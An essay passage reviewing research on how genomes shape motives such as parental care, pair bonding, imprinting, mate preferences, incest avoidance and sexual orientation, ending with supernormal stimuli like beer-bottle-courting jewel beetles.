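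The bond is therefore extremely specific, but people can easily redirect it. Shepherds have long persuaded bereaved ewes to adopt orphans by dressing the orphan in the dead lamb's skin. Ewes with no sense of smell let other ewes' lambs suckle, as *Dairy Buffalo Behavior* notes in a discussion of how mothers identify their young. The mother need not even belong to the same species. In an experiment that Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys* describes, Kendrick had goats foster 21 newborn lambs and sheep foster 18 newborn goats. (The males grew up to prefer mates of their foster mother's species, an example of sexual imprinting.)

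### Neurons that switch care on and off

Mouse pups stay in the nest, so their parents have less need to tell them apart. Instead, adults change how they treat pups in general. Virgin females usually care for any pups they meet, while virgin male laboratory mice usually attack them. Males become protective about three weeks after mating and stay that way until the pups reach weaning age, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Catherine Dulac and her team locate neurons tied to parental behavior* (2015).

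*Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior* (Wu, Autry and colleagues, 2014) reports how male mice treated pups at several stages after mating. Males still attacked pups 10 to 12 days after mating. At 17 to 20 days none did, and half behaved like fathers. By 25 to 27 days, all of them did. Mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, so males become paternal around the time their own pups would be born. A male doesn't need a concept of paternity for this to work, but the same timing could presumably lead him to care for another male's pups.

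Virgin males also have the circuits for care. Wu and colleagues found that virgin males with a genetic defect in the vomeronasal organ, a scent detector in the nose, rarely attacked pups, and that many cared for them. Scent from the pups must normally trigger the attack and suppress care.

Much of that caring behaviour depends on neurons in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus that produce the signalling molecule galanin. Wu and colleagues used a virus to kill about 60% of these neurons on average. Three weeks after mating, only 2 of the 14 males that had lost more than half of the neurons behaved like fathers, compared with 9 of 12 control males, which got the same injection but lacked the added gene that makes the virus deadly to these neurons. Virgin females with similar losses stopped caring for pups, and some attacked them. Most mothers with such losses failed to return all their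 scattered pups to the nest. No mother or father with heavy losses attacked pups, so parenthood must also suppress attacks in some other way.

The researchers then used light to activate the galanin neurons in virgin males whenever they touched a pup. Without the light, the males attacked in 18 of 19 trials. With it, they attacked in only 2 of 18 and often groomed the pup instead. But the light produced no other kind of parental care, so activating these neurons isn't enough to trigger everything a parent does.

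Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) showed in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* that the galanin neurons form largely separate groups, each with its own target in the brain. The team activated and silenced three of these groups.

| Target of the neurons | Effect of activating them | Effect of silencing them in virgin females |
|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal grey | More grooming of pups; fewer attacks by virgin males | Less grooming |
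| Ventral tegmental area, part of the reward system | More climbing over a barrier to reach pups | Less climbing |
| Medial amygdala, which processes social scents | Less fighting between males; females sniffed a male intruder less | No clear effect on social behaviour |

When their reward-system connections were artificially activated, some virgin males climbed over the barrier to reach the pups and then attacked them. Wanting to reach a pup and being kind to it are evidently separate parts of what looks like one motive. The two normally work together, as Kohl and colleagues note that in natural conditions the neurons involved are active only during parental behaviour.

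Other cells control the galanin neurons. In *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, researchers activated a nearby group of neurons in mothers when no pups were present. The share of active cells among the galanin neurons most closely tied to parenting rose from 7.7% to 48.1%.

### A cross between devoted and neglectful fathers

Oldfield mice are monogamous, and the fathers do nearly as much for their pups as the mothers. Deer mice are promiscuous, and the fathers do little. Bendesky, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice*, used this difference to look for the genes involved. They first had each species raise the other's pups. When those pups became parents, nearly all their behaviour was typical of their own species, though male deer mice raised by oldfield parents licked and retrieved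 their pups less than other deer mice did.

The researchers then crossed the species, bred the hybrids with each other, and measured how 769 of the grandchildren treated their own young. They found 12 regions of the genome that affected care. Eight had different effects in males and females, so fathers could evolve to be more caring without mothers changing in the same way. Some regions affected several behaviours, such as huddling, licking and retrieving pups, while others affected only nest building.

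The region with the strongest effect influenced nest building and contained 498 genes. Only four had differences likely to change how their proteins worked, and none was a convincing candidate. Bendesky and colleagues therefore looked for genes whose activity in the hypothalamus differed. The gene for vasopressin, a hormone closely related to oxytocin, stood out because it was 2.8 times as active in deer mice, which build poorer nests.

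When the researchers put vasopressin into the brains of oldfield parents, the animals did less nest building but otherwise cared for their pups normally. Oxytocin had no such effect. In laboratory mice, silencing vasopressin neurons increased nest building and activating them reduced it. Selection may therefore have produced better nest builders partly by weakening vasopressin's inhibition of the behavior. *Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice* reports that the two species also have different numbers of vasopressin, oxytocin and certain galanin neurons in the preoptic area. But the vasopressin gene is only the best candidate in a large genomic region, and nobody has shown which DNA change is responsible.

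If each of the 12 regions contained one changed letter, specifying all 12 changes would take about 400 bits. This estimate uses the same method as the one for burrowing, and it also leaves out the machinery that the two species share.

### Prairie voles without the oxytocin receptor

Prairie voles are small rodents that form lasting pairs. Like the ewe, a vole becomes attached to one individual that its genome couldn't have specified. Researchers usually test the bond by letting a vole choose between its partner and a stranger of the opposite sex. A bonded vole huddles with its partner and often attacks the stranger.

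For decades, evidence suggested that pair bonding in prairie voles depended on the receptors for two hormones, oxytocin and vasopressin. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* summarises the classic experiments. Oxytocin infused into a female's brain made her prefer a particular male, and a drug that blocked oxytocin prevented this. In males, blocking one vasopressin receptor before mating could prevent the bond. In 2004, Miranda Lim, Larry Young and their colleagues used a virus to add copies of the prairie vole's vasopressin receptor gene to the forebrains of male meadow voles, which don't normally form pairs. The treated males preferred their partners, which made it seem that one gene could make an animal faithful.

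Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, tested whether attachment and parental care depend on the oxytocin receptor. They edited the receptor's gene to produce three separate lines of voles with no working receptor. After a week with a partner, males and females from all three lines preferred that partner to a stranger. Voles from the two lines tested as parents also cared for their pups about as well as normal voles did. Mothers without the receptor raised fewer and lighter pups, probably because they released less milk.

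One explanation is that the drugs in the earlier experiments also affected other receptors. Another is that voles lacking the receptor from conception developed another way to bond. Berendzen and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, but could not rule it out. Oxytocin can also act through a vasopressin receptor, so each system may compensate for the loss of the other.

Later experiments found that losing the oxytocin receptor did affect how voles bond. In *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, voles without it formed partner preferences more slowly and were less likely to reject new potential mates. Robert Sanders, writing for the University of California, reports that they took about twice as long as normal voles to bond. Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*,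 found that females without the receptor were less interested than normal in a male they had just met, while males without it were more interested in a new female. Once the females had bonded, they treated their partners much as normal females did. The loss had a greater effect on friendships between females. According to The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships*, females without the receptor struggled to make friends and didn't prefer their friends to strangers.

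The vole experiments count against explaining a motive by a single gene. Changing one gene can strengthen or weaken a bond, as it apparently did in the meadow voles, but only if the rest of the machinery is already there. And if a bond forms without a gene that seemed essential, at least one other route must lead to it. Backup routes make a motive more reliable, but they take more information to specify than a single route would. If evolution did supply spare routes to a pair bond, genomic storage can't have been very limited, although those routes may have evolved for other purposes.

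### Chicks, hens and faces

Newly hatched chicks have the ewe's problem in reverse, because they must learn whom to follow. They do this through filial imprinting, which is easy to misdirect. Goslings imprinted on Konrad Lorenz and followed him, and chicks will imprint on a rotating red box if it is the first conspicuous thing they see.

Chicks follow some objects more readily than others. In the 1980s, Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and their colleagues at Cambridge hatched chicks in darkness and later let them choose between a red box and a stuffed junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken. Chicks that had seen neither object came to prefer the junglefowl within about a day if they had also had some general stimulation, such as running in a wheel in the dark.

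The researchers then cut up and rearranged the stuffed bird and found that the chicks were responding mainly to its head and neck. A jumbled bird with an intact head attracted the chicks about as well as a whole one. So did a stuffed duck, and even a stuffed polecat, an animal that eats chickens. The inborn template is therefore very rough. But a polecat is rarely the first animal a chick sees, so the template is enough to direct the chick's attention to its mother while it learns what she looks like.

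The template for hen-like shapes and the learning also depend on different parts of the brain. When the Cambridge group damaged a small region of the forebrain, chicks had trouble learning to recognise a particular object or bird, but they still preferred things shaped like hens. This fits the division between a steering subsystem and a learning subsystem. Asterisk suggests that birds fed by their parents have reward signals that help them imprint.

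Human babies may start with something similar. In 1975, Carolyn Goren, Merrill Sarty and Paul Wu showed simple drawings to babies who were nine minutes old on average. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a face than to follow the same features scrambled. Johnson and John Morton later proposed that babies have an inborn mechanism that directs them towards faces and a separate one that learns what individual faces look like.

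Critics think newborns' preference for face-like patterns might have nothing to do with faces. Francesca Simion and her colleagues found that newborns prefer many patterns with more detail in the upper half, including some that look nothing like a face. But Teresa Farroni and her colleagues reported in 2005 that the preference for face-like patterns disappeared when they reversed the contrast, putting light features on a dark background. Eyes and mouths are usually darker than the skin around them, so this result suggests a detector tuned at least partly to faces.

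The dispute matters less for how much information the genome must supply. Most top-heavy, high-contrast objects that come close to a newborn are faces, so even a general bias toward such objects would give the baby plenty of faces to learn from. These experiments show how that learning could start, but not how a baby who looks at faces becomes attached to anyone.

### Cuckoos and adopted children

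A reed warbler weighs about 12 grams and will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size, even though the chick has thrown the warbler's own eggs out of the nest. In 1998, Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble showed that the chick gets so much food by calling so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood. When they put a single blackbird chick about the size of a cuckoo chick in a warbler's nest, the parents brought it less food than they would a cuckoo, but they brought about as much when a loudspeaker beside the nest played cuckoo calls.

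Other animals make it unlikely that a warbler's genome is too small to hold a better test. Superb fairy-wrens, which have similarly small brains, abandon about 40% of the chicks of one cuckoo species. Michael Beecher and his colleagues found that bank swallows, which nest in crowded colonies, learn to recognise their own chicks' calls at about the age when the chicks start to fly and could get mixed up. Rough-winged swallows, which nest alone, readily accept strange chicks. Bendesky and colleagues found that oldfield and deer mouse parents generally treated pups of the other species like their own. Parents seem to discriminate carefully where mistakes would otherwise be common, as sheep do in a flock.

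Discrimination also has a price, because a parent may reject its own young by mistake. Suppose that cuckoos take over 5% of nests and that a suspicious host would recognise 90% of cuckoo chicks. Rejecting a cuckoo can't bring back the lost eggs, but it saves effort worth, say, one future chick. Wrongly rejecting a healthy brood loses four chicks. If $f$ is the share of healthy broods that the host rejects by mistake, suspicion pays only when

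$$0.05 \times 0.9 \times 1 > 0.95 \times f \times 4$$

This requires $f$ to be below about 1.2%. With these made-up but reasonable numbers, a host that wrongly rejected even 2% of its own broods would do better to feed every chick in its nest.

Learning doesn't always help a cuckoo's host recognise its own young. Arnon Lotem pointed out in 1993 that a host could memorise the chicks in its first nest and reject any that looked different later. But if that nest contained a cuckoo, the cuckoo would be the only chick, and the host would then reject its own young for the rest of its life. Learning to recognise eggs is safer, because the host's own eggs are still in the nest when the cuckoo's egg arrives. This may be why many hosts reject odd eggs but accept odd chicks. A ewe can rely on learning because the first lamb she meets after giving birth is rarely another ewe's.

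A warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick lowers its own genetic fitness, and in that sense makes an error, but nothing in the warbler has malfunctioned. It responds to a gaping mouth and begging calls in its nest, as its ancestors did, and on average that rule may have served them better than a stricter one. The same is true of a ewe that accepts an orphan lamb dressed in her dead lamb's skin.

Human adoption is harder to classify. The anthropologist Joan Silk found in 1980 that people in many Pacific island societies mostly adopted the children of close relatives. Where that was common, a readiness to love a child in one's care would often have increased inclusive fitness. Many adoptive parents today raise children who aren't related to them, and they seem no less devoted. Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell (2007) compared American families with young schoolchildren and found that adoptive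 couples invested more time and money in their children than other families. Much of the difference was due to income and similar factors. After accounting for these, adoptive couples invested about as much as couples raising their genetic children.

Adoptive parents are an unusual group because they badly wanted a child and agencies had usually screened them. Living with a child doesn't always produce the same devotion. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found that Canadian stepparents were many times more likely than genetic parents to kill a young child in their care, though researchers still argue about how much of that gap comes from other differences between the families. Still, unlike a deceived warbler, adoptive parents usually know that the child isn't their genetic offspring, and they love the child anyway. This shows that human parental love doesn't require a belief about shared genes.

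## Mate preferences and sexual desire

Millidge's argument from human sexual desire depends on five premises about how people develop:

1. Desire switches on suddenly around puberty.
2. Hormones cause much of the change, although they can't wire particular synapses.
3. What a child experiences before puberty makes little difference.
4. People want sex before they have had any.
5. More than 95% of people come to want the kind of sex that would have produced children in ancestral conditions.

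Millidge presented his essay as mostly a set of interesting questions and cited almost no data for these premises, some of which hold up much better than others.

### Puberty and hormones

Puberty begins when a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus starts releasing a hormone in regular pulses. The pulses act on the pituitary gland, whose hormones make the testes or ovaries produce testosterone or oestrogen. In 2003, two research groups found that people who lack a working receptor for kisspeptin, a molecule that drives these neurons, don't go through puberty without treatment. The switch for puberty is therefore in the steering subsystem, and the genome can set its timing without information about what the child has learned.

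But attraction often starts before this switch. In 2000, Gilbert Herdt and Martha McClintock reviewed studies in which people recalled their first sexual attraction. The average age was about ten for both same-sex and other-sex attraction. Many ten-year-olds haven't reached puberty in the usual sense, though their adrenal glands have been producing more male-type hormones for a few years. People may misremember their age, but a gradual start fits these reports better than a sudden one. Since most people first have sex years later, the reports also support Millidge's fourth premise.

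Wanting sex before having it doesn't rule out learning, however. A child who feels a flutter of excitement near a classmate has already had an innate reaction, and Byrnes's predictors could learn which people and situations come before it.

Hormones also affect sexual behaviour long before puberty. In 1959, Charles Phoenix and his colleagues gave testosterone to pregnant guinea pigs. As adults, the daughters mounted other animals more than normal females did, and they seldom adopted the female mating posture even after injections of the hormones that usually produce it. Biologists concluded that hormones organise circuits early in life and activate them later. If the same is true of humans, less of the circuitry has to develop during puberty than Millidge supposes.

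He also underestimates how precisely a hormone can act. Although it spreads through the whole brain, only cells with the right receptor respond. In 2019, Sayaka Inoue, Nirao Shah and their colleagues found that one group of hypothalamic neurons in female mice makes about three times as many connections with its target during the fertile part of each cycle, then loses the extra ones. Oestrogen controls this change. A rise in oestrogen may convey only one bit, like the cold that makes some animals grow thicker coats, because the mouse's genes have already determined which cells will respond.

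### What might trigger attraction

A hormone can make a teenager want sex, but something else has to direct that desire towards particular people. *Neuroscience of human sexual attraction triggers (3 hypotheses)* (Byrnes, 2025) proposes three ways this could happen.

In Byrnes's first hypothesis, innate detectors in the brainstem respond directly to certain sights or sounds, much as a mouse's brain responds to a looming shadow. In his second, when you look at somebody, your cortex may briefly activate some of the patterns that normally represent your own size and shape. Innate circuits could then use those patterns to estimate the other person's build, although Byrnes says he is "still a bit hazy on the details".

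Byrnes develops the third hypothesis furthest, and mainly for women. Under this hypothesis, if a woman's heart rate and alertness jump just as she notices or thinks about somebody, the jump helps to cause attraction. Tall, famous or powerful men would be more attractive because dealing with them feels important. Such men might also have made useful mates, since they could protect or provide for a family. Other inputs matter too. A man who threatens a woman will raise her heart rate, but she won't see him as a friend, which Byrnes thinks the circuit also requires.

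If the rest of Byrnes's model of social instincts is right, this mechanism would need only about one more connection between two groups of cells in the hypothalamus, which would take about 28 bits to specify by the earlier figures. But the evidence for it is thin. Byrnes relies largely on stereotypes and everyday observation, and says he wrote the essay quickly without studying the literature thoroughly. His most vivid example is the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt flushed and fluttery on a date, decided she must be attracted to the man, then went home and came down with flu. Barrett herself thinks she misinterpreted her symptoms. When a reader pointed to an experiment on roller-coaster riders that seemed to support a link between arousal and attraction, Byrnes gave it little weight because the effect was small and one result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

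### A butterfly's preference for red

Biologists have traced one mate preference in *Heliconius* butterflies to a particular gene. These tropical butterflies have bright wings that warn birds they are poisonous, and males also use the colours to choose mates. LMU Munich's *How butterflies choose mates* (2024) describes the experiments Matteo Rossi, Richard Merrill and their colleagues carried out in Colombia. In hundreds of trials, males of two red-banded species preferred red females, while males of a white-banded species preferred white ones.

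The preference for red was associated with a stretch of DNA that one red species had acquired from the other when their ancestors interbred. *Visual mate preference evolution during butterfly speciation* (2020) had narrowed the search to a few candidate genes, and the newer work identified *regucalcin1*. When the researchers silenced this gene, males were worse at courting females of their own species.

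Silencing a gene can disrupt a behaviour that the gene doesn't specifically control, so the silencing experiment alone doesn't show that *regucalcin1* has anything to do with red in particular. The stronger evidence is that natural differences in and around the gene are associated with which colour males court. Merrill (2025) explains in *Is beauty beyond the eye of the butterfly?* that *regucalcin1* is close to *optix*, the gene that controls the red band, so offspring tend to inherit the colour and the preference together. *A model-free method for genealogical inference without phasing* (2025) reanalysed the butterflies' genomes and found clearer signs that both had passed from one species to the other.

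VanKuren, Buerkle and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic, developmental, and neural changes underlying the evolution of butterfly mate preference*, studied a population in Ecuador in which some butterflies are white and others yellow. Yellow males prefer yellow females, while white males court both equally. The researchers sequenced 113 males and found that their choices were associated with variation on four chromosomes. The best candidate was a single-letter change in the DNA. Each copy of one version shifted a male's choices by about 11 percentage points, though this is probably an overestimate.

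A butterfly of this kind has roughly 300 million letters in its genome. By the same calculation as for the burrowing mice, an edit of about 30 bits might noticeably change which females a male courts. VanKuren and colleagues also found a possible mechanism in the eye. White and yellow wings differ mainly in how much ultraviolet light they reflect. In males, cells sensitive to longer wavelengths inhibit some of the ultraviolet-sensitive cells, and the proportion of inhibited cells differed between white and yellow males. This is only a correlation so far, but it suggests that selection could redirect an existing sexual drive by altering a few connections near the start of the visual system.

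Colour is an easier target for a genome than a learned concept, because the cells that detect it are always in the eye.

### Finches that court the wrong species

Male zebra finches learn what a mate looks like. In experiments that began in the 1960s, the biologist Klaus Immelmann had Bengalese finches raise zebra finch chicks. The males grew up to court Bengalese females and mostly ignored their own species. Some paired with a zebra finch and raised young with her when Immelmann gave them no alternative, but they usually went back to courting Bengalese finches when they had a choice again.

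This is sexual imprinting, which also occurred in the male goats fostered by sheep. The birds inherit a sexual drive and a rule for choosing its target, roughly "court females that resemble whoever raised you". In the wild, a zebra finch's parents nearly always belong to its own species, so the genome doesn't have to contain a description of a zebra finch.

Early experience also shapes sexual behaviour in mammals. Thomas Fillion and Elliott Blass reported in 1986 that male rats that had suckled from lemon-scented mothers later ejaculated sooner with females that had the same scent. Male rhesus monkeys that Harry Harlow raised in isolation became sexually aroused as adults but often couldn't mate. So Millidge's third premise is wrong about several animals. The sexual drive can survive a very strange upbringing, as he would expect, but its target and the ability to mate depend much more on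 experience.

### What men and women look for

In *Sex differences in human mate preferences*, Buss (1989) used questionnaires to ask 10,047 people in 37 samples from 33 countries what they wanted in a mate. He predicted that women would care more about a partner's resources, because pregnancy and nursing make having children take more of their time and energy, and that men would care more about signs of fertility, such as youth and good looks. Women gave more weight than men to financial prospects in 36 of the 37 samples, and men gave more weight to looks in 34.

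For decades, most research on cultural differences in these preferences reused Buss's data. Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues (2020) gathered new data for *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries*, asking 14,399 people to describe their ideal long-term partner on scales from 1 to 7. The standardised difference in the table is the gap between the sexes divided by the typical spread of the ratings.

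| Quality of an ideal partner | Women's average | Men's average | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good financial prospects | 5.48 | 5.11 | 0.30, higher for women |
| Physical attractiveness | 5.56 | 5.85 | 0.27, higher for men |
| Kindness | 6.23 | 6.12 | 0.12, higher for women |
| Intelligence | 6.03 | 5.92 | 0.12, higher for women |
| Health | 6.10 | 6.00 | 0.09, higher for women |

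These differences are very consistent but small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that a randomly chosen woman wants a richer partner than a randomly chosen man does is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.30}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 58\%$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A coin toss would give 50%. When Walter and colleagues used all five ratings to guess each person's sex, they were right 63% of the time, although guessing "woman" every time would have been right for 55% of this sample. Both sexes also wanted kindness, health and intelligence more than looks or money. If genes do produce the sex differences, they shift people's preferences slightly and don't give men and women different targets.

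The size of these sex differences also varies between countries. The difference in how much men and women valued money in a partner ranged from 0.12 in Spain to 0.56 in China. Men valued looks more than women did by 0.50 in Brazil, while women valued them slightly more in China.

Stated ideals may not match what people feel when they meet someone. UC Davis reports that Paul Eastwick and his colleagues analysed 4,500 blind dates between people looking for a long-term partner. Men and women were equally, though only slightly, more attracted to younger dates. That is hard to reconcile with the usual finding that women prefer older men.

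#### The social-role explanation

Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood argued in 1999 that these sex differences come from the roles men and women occupy. Men are stronger on average and women bear and nurse children, so societies have tended to divide work between the sexes, and men's work has usually brought more money and status. A woman who can't earn much herself has good reason to want a husband who can. A man with a good income can give more weight to looks. People who grow up with these arrangements also learn what others expect of each sex. On this account, the differences appear everywhere because people everywhere live in these circumstances, and the genome needs to supply only bodies, an ordinary capacity to learn, and a wish for a comfortable life.

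This is a serious alternative, because it makes the same prediction as Buss about nearly every country in his sample. But it also predicts that the gaps between men and women should shrink as the sexes become more equal. Eagly and Wood reanalysed Buss's data and found that the difference in preferred age did shrink, as did one of two measures of the difference in how much they valued earning capacity.

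Walter and colleagues found clear evidence that sex differences are smaller in more equal countries only for age. On average, women's partners were 2.4 years older than the women and men's partners were 2.3 years younger than the men, a standardised difference of 0.96. This difference was smaller by 0.15, or about a sixth, for each standard deviation increase in equality between countries. But equality had almost no relation to the sex difference in how much people valued looks, and only one of six measures of equality predicted a smaller difference in how much they valued money.

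Defenders of the social-role account can reply that no country has yet reached equality, and that a national index is a poor measure of the choices a particular woman faces. Both points are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test. Buss's account doesn't explain variation between countries much better. Some of his colleagues had predicted that people would value looks more where infectious disease is common, but Walter and colleagues found no such pattern.

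#### Men who have never seen a woman

*Even Men Born Blind Prefer a Low Waist to Hip Ratio* (Dolan, 2010) describes an experiment by Johan Karremans, Willem Frankenhuis and Sander Arons. Preferences for body shape could come from films and magazines, so the researchers tested nineteen men who had been blind from birth. The men felt two mannequins, one with a waist 70% as wide as its hips and the other 84%, and rated how attractive each was out of ten. Nineteen sighted men looked at the same mannequins, and another nineteen felt them while blindfolded.

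| Group | Narrower waist | Wider waist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind from birth | 7 | 6.25 | 0.75 |
| Sighted, looking | 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Sighted, blindfolded | 7.5 | 7 | 0.5 |

Karremans and his colleagues suggest that seeing women strengthens the preference, because men who looked at the mannequins had a stronger preference than blind men. But the blindfolded men had been seeing women all their lives, and their preference was the weakest of the three groups. Perhaps a waist is just harder to judge by touch. The differences between groups could also be due to chance, since each group had only nineteen men and the averages are rough.

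The result makes it less likely that this preference depends entirely on a visual detector, as it would in the simplest version of Byrnes's first hypothesis. It doesn't show that the preference is innate. Blind men hear others describe attractive figures, and they may prefer a more typically female shape because they know that women usually have narrower waists than men. Studies of isolated groups, including the Matsigenka of Peru, have also found no preference for a waist-to-hip ratio as low as 0.7.

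Scheller, Matorres and colleagues (2021) surveyed 38 blind and 56 sighted people for *The Role of Vision in the Emergence of Mate Preferences*. Blind men rated a partner's physical attractiveness as less important than sighted men did, while blind and sighted women rated it about the same. About half of the blind participants had lost their sight after infancy, so the survey is a weaker test of what develops without any vision. Still, if genes push men to care about looks, how much they care seems to depend partly on being able to see.

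### Avoiding siblings

Most people find the idea of sex with a sibling disgusting. This aversion is useful because the children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene. People can't perceive shared genes directly, so any evolved aversion has to rely on cues. The Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed in 1891 that the main cue is growing up together. If he was right, unrelated children raised together should also come to find each other unattractive.

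The anthropologist Arthur Wolf tested whether growing up together reduces later sexual desire by studying the records of more than 14,000 women in Taiwan, where poor families often used to adopt a baby girl and raise her as their son's future wife. Women who had grown up with their husbands had fewer children and divorced more often than those who had met them as adults. Critics pointed out that families often treated adopted girls badly, and that many people looked down on such marriages. Wolf replied that adopted girls who married into other families had about as many children as anyone else. The effect was also strongest when the girl had arrived before the age of about three, which poor treatment or low status doesn't easily explain.

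On Israeli kibbutzim, children of similar ages used to sleep, eat and bathe together in communal houses. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people raised on kibbutzim and reported in 1971 that no couple had spent all of their first six years in the same group. This may not have been due to a lack of attraction, since each group contained only a few possible partners, all about the same age, and everyone met many more during military service. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 former kibbutz children for a 2009 study, many remembered being attracted to members of their group and few remembered feeling disgust. Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel found in 2012 that people who had lived with a peer for longer reported more aversion to sex with that person. Living together as children probably weakens attraction but doesn't reliably eliminate it.

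Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides looked for the cues in ordinary families. In 2007 they reported asking about 600 people how disgusting they would find sex with a particular sibling, how many favours they did for that sibling, and whether they would donate a kidney to them. Older children can see their mother caring for a new baby, which is strong evidence that the baby is their sibling. For people who had seen this, years of living together made little further difference to their answers. Younger siblings can't have seen their elders as newborns, and their disgust and generosity both increased with the number of years they had lived together.

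The proposed rule needs two cues and a way of choosing between them:

- if you saw your mother nursing this child as a newborn, treat the child as a sibling;
- if not, use the number of years you have lived together.

Such a rule could be short and still identify particular individuals, like a ewe's way of picking out her lamb. It can also misfire, creating a sexual aversion to an unrelated childhood playmate or failing to create one between siblings whom adoption separated at birth. Lieberman and her colleagues couldn't assign children to families at random, so other differences between siblings may explain part of their result. But the pattern is what we would expect if the aversion targeted a set of cues rather than genetic relatedness itself.

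### Variation in what people desire

Whether Millidge's 95% figure is right depends on what counts as the target. The psychologist Anthony Bogaert's 2004 analysis of a large British survey from the 1990s found that about 1% of people said they had never felt sexual attraction to anyone. Many such people now call themselves asexual. If the target is attraction to anyone at all, roughly 99% of people develop it.

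In Gallup's 2024 surveys of American adults, 3.4% identified as gay or lesbian and 5.2% as bisexual. Adding Bogaert's 1% to the 3.4% suggests that about 95% of people feel some attraction to the other sex, which is close to Millidge's number. But only about 86% told Gallup they were straight, and 5% didn't answer. Among the youngest adults, more than a fifth identified as something other than straight. Genes can't have changed that much in two generations, so the rise must reflect changes in how people understand, describe or act on their feelings.

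Millidge also counts unusual sexual interests as rare, but the evidence is against him. Christian Joyal and Julie Carpentier surveyed 1,040 adults in Quebec and reported in 2017 that nearly half were interested in at least one activity that psychiatrists have classed as unusual, such as fetishism or masochism. Most of these interests probably exist alongside more common ones, so they needn't reduce anyone's chance of having children. But they show that the target of sexual desire is broader and more varied than intercourse.

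Some of this variety may come from experience long before puberty. Magnus Enquist and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 members of online groups for people attracted to pregnant or breastfeeding women. They reported in 2011 that these people were unusually likely to have younger siblings, and so to have seen their own mothers pregnant or nursing when they were small. The participants were self-selected, but the pattern resembles sexual imprinting. Byrnes suggests another possibility, that many fetishes involve things that raise physiological arousal anyway, such as pain, disgust or touching ticklish body parts like the feet.

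Sexual orientation has several known influences, none of them decisive. A 2019 study of nearly half a million people, led by Andrea Ganna, found no single gene for same-sex behaviour. Common genetic variants together accounted for 8% to 25% of the variation in whether people had ever had a same-sex partner. Each older brother increases a man's odds of being gay by about a third, which would raise a 2% chance to roughly 2.6%. Bogaert found that only older brothers born to the same mother have this effect, even if the boys grew up apart, so the cause is probably something in the womb.

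Biologists have proposed several ways in which same-sex attraction could have been compatible with high inclusive fitness, or even increased it. Sex may strengthen alliances, as it seems to among bonobos. Genes that make same-sex attraction more likely in some people may help their relatives to have more children. People without children of their own may help to raise their nieces and nephews. That last idea has to meet a demanding standard, because a parent shares half of their genes with a child but an uncle shares only a quarter with a niece:

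$$\frac{1/2}{1/4} = 2$$

A person would therefore have to add two nieces or nephews to the family for each child they didn't have. Paul Vasey and his colleagues found that Samoan *fa'afafine*, who are male at birth, live in a feminine role and are mostly attracted to men, are unusually generous uncles. Studies in several other countries haven't found the same. Bisexuality needs less explanation, because it doesn't rule out having children in the usual way.

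Millidge says that if evolution tuned these proportions to increase fitness, its control over human desire is even better than he claimed. But biologists can't measure evolution's precision by treating whatever people want as its target. Unless they can establish independently which mixture of desires selection favoured, the survey figures measure how much sexual targets vary, and 5% isn't an error rate. The figures suggest that human genomes make sexual attraction of some kind very reliable, fix the sex of the partner less tightly, and leave many of the details to development and experience.

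## Why evolution installed proxies instead of a desire for genetic fitness

Before reliable contraception, sexual desire usually led to children, but it isn't a desire for children, let alone for genetic fitness. The other motives described so far are proxies too. A mouse runs from growing shadows, a ewe feeds the lamb she licked after giving birth, and a cuckoo's host feeds whatever begs in its nest. So a defender of the bandwidth argument can accept every example and still object that the most important motive, a general desire for fitness, is missing. No animal seems to have evolved one, even though differences in fitness have determined which genes spread for as long as there have been animals. More examples of precise proxies can't answer this objection, because an animal with very precise proxies may still leave no descendants if its surroundings change.

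### Gulls, beetles and birth control

Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. Around 1950, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Albert Perdeck found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also described an oystercatcher that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of its own. Ethologists call an exaggerated cue like this a supernormal stimulus.

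Selection can correct a detector's mistakes only if they happen and reduce fitness. Wild gull chicks don't hatch next to striped rods, so a preference for the rods wouldn't have reduced a chick's fitness. If bigger eggs were usually healthier, a bird that followed the rule "prefer the bigger egg" would do well, and the rule wouldn't need an upper limit unless the bird encountered an artificial egg too big to hatch.

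Sometimes people create a supernormal stimulus by accident. In 1983, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small glass bumps that reflect light, which according to Wikipedia's *Julodimorpha bakewelli* made them resemble giant females. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) reports that Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed them. National Geographic's *Jewel beetles misplaced affection has deadly consequences* adds that ants can attack a male while he is trying to mate with a bottle.

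The beetles' mistake is specific. Gwynne recalled that they ignored beer cans and wine bottles of a slightly different brown. A precise detector can therefore fail completely as a guide to fitness if something new matches it.

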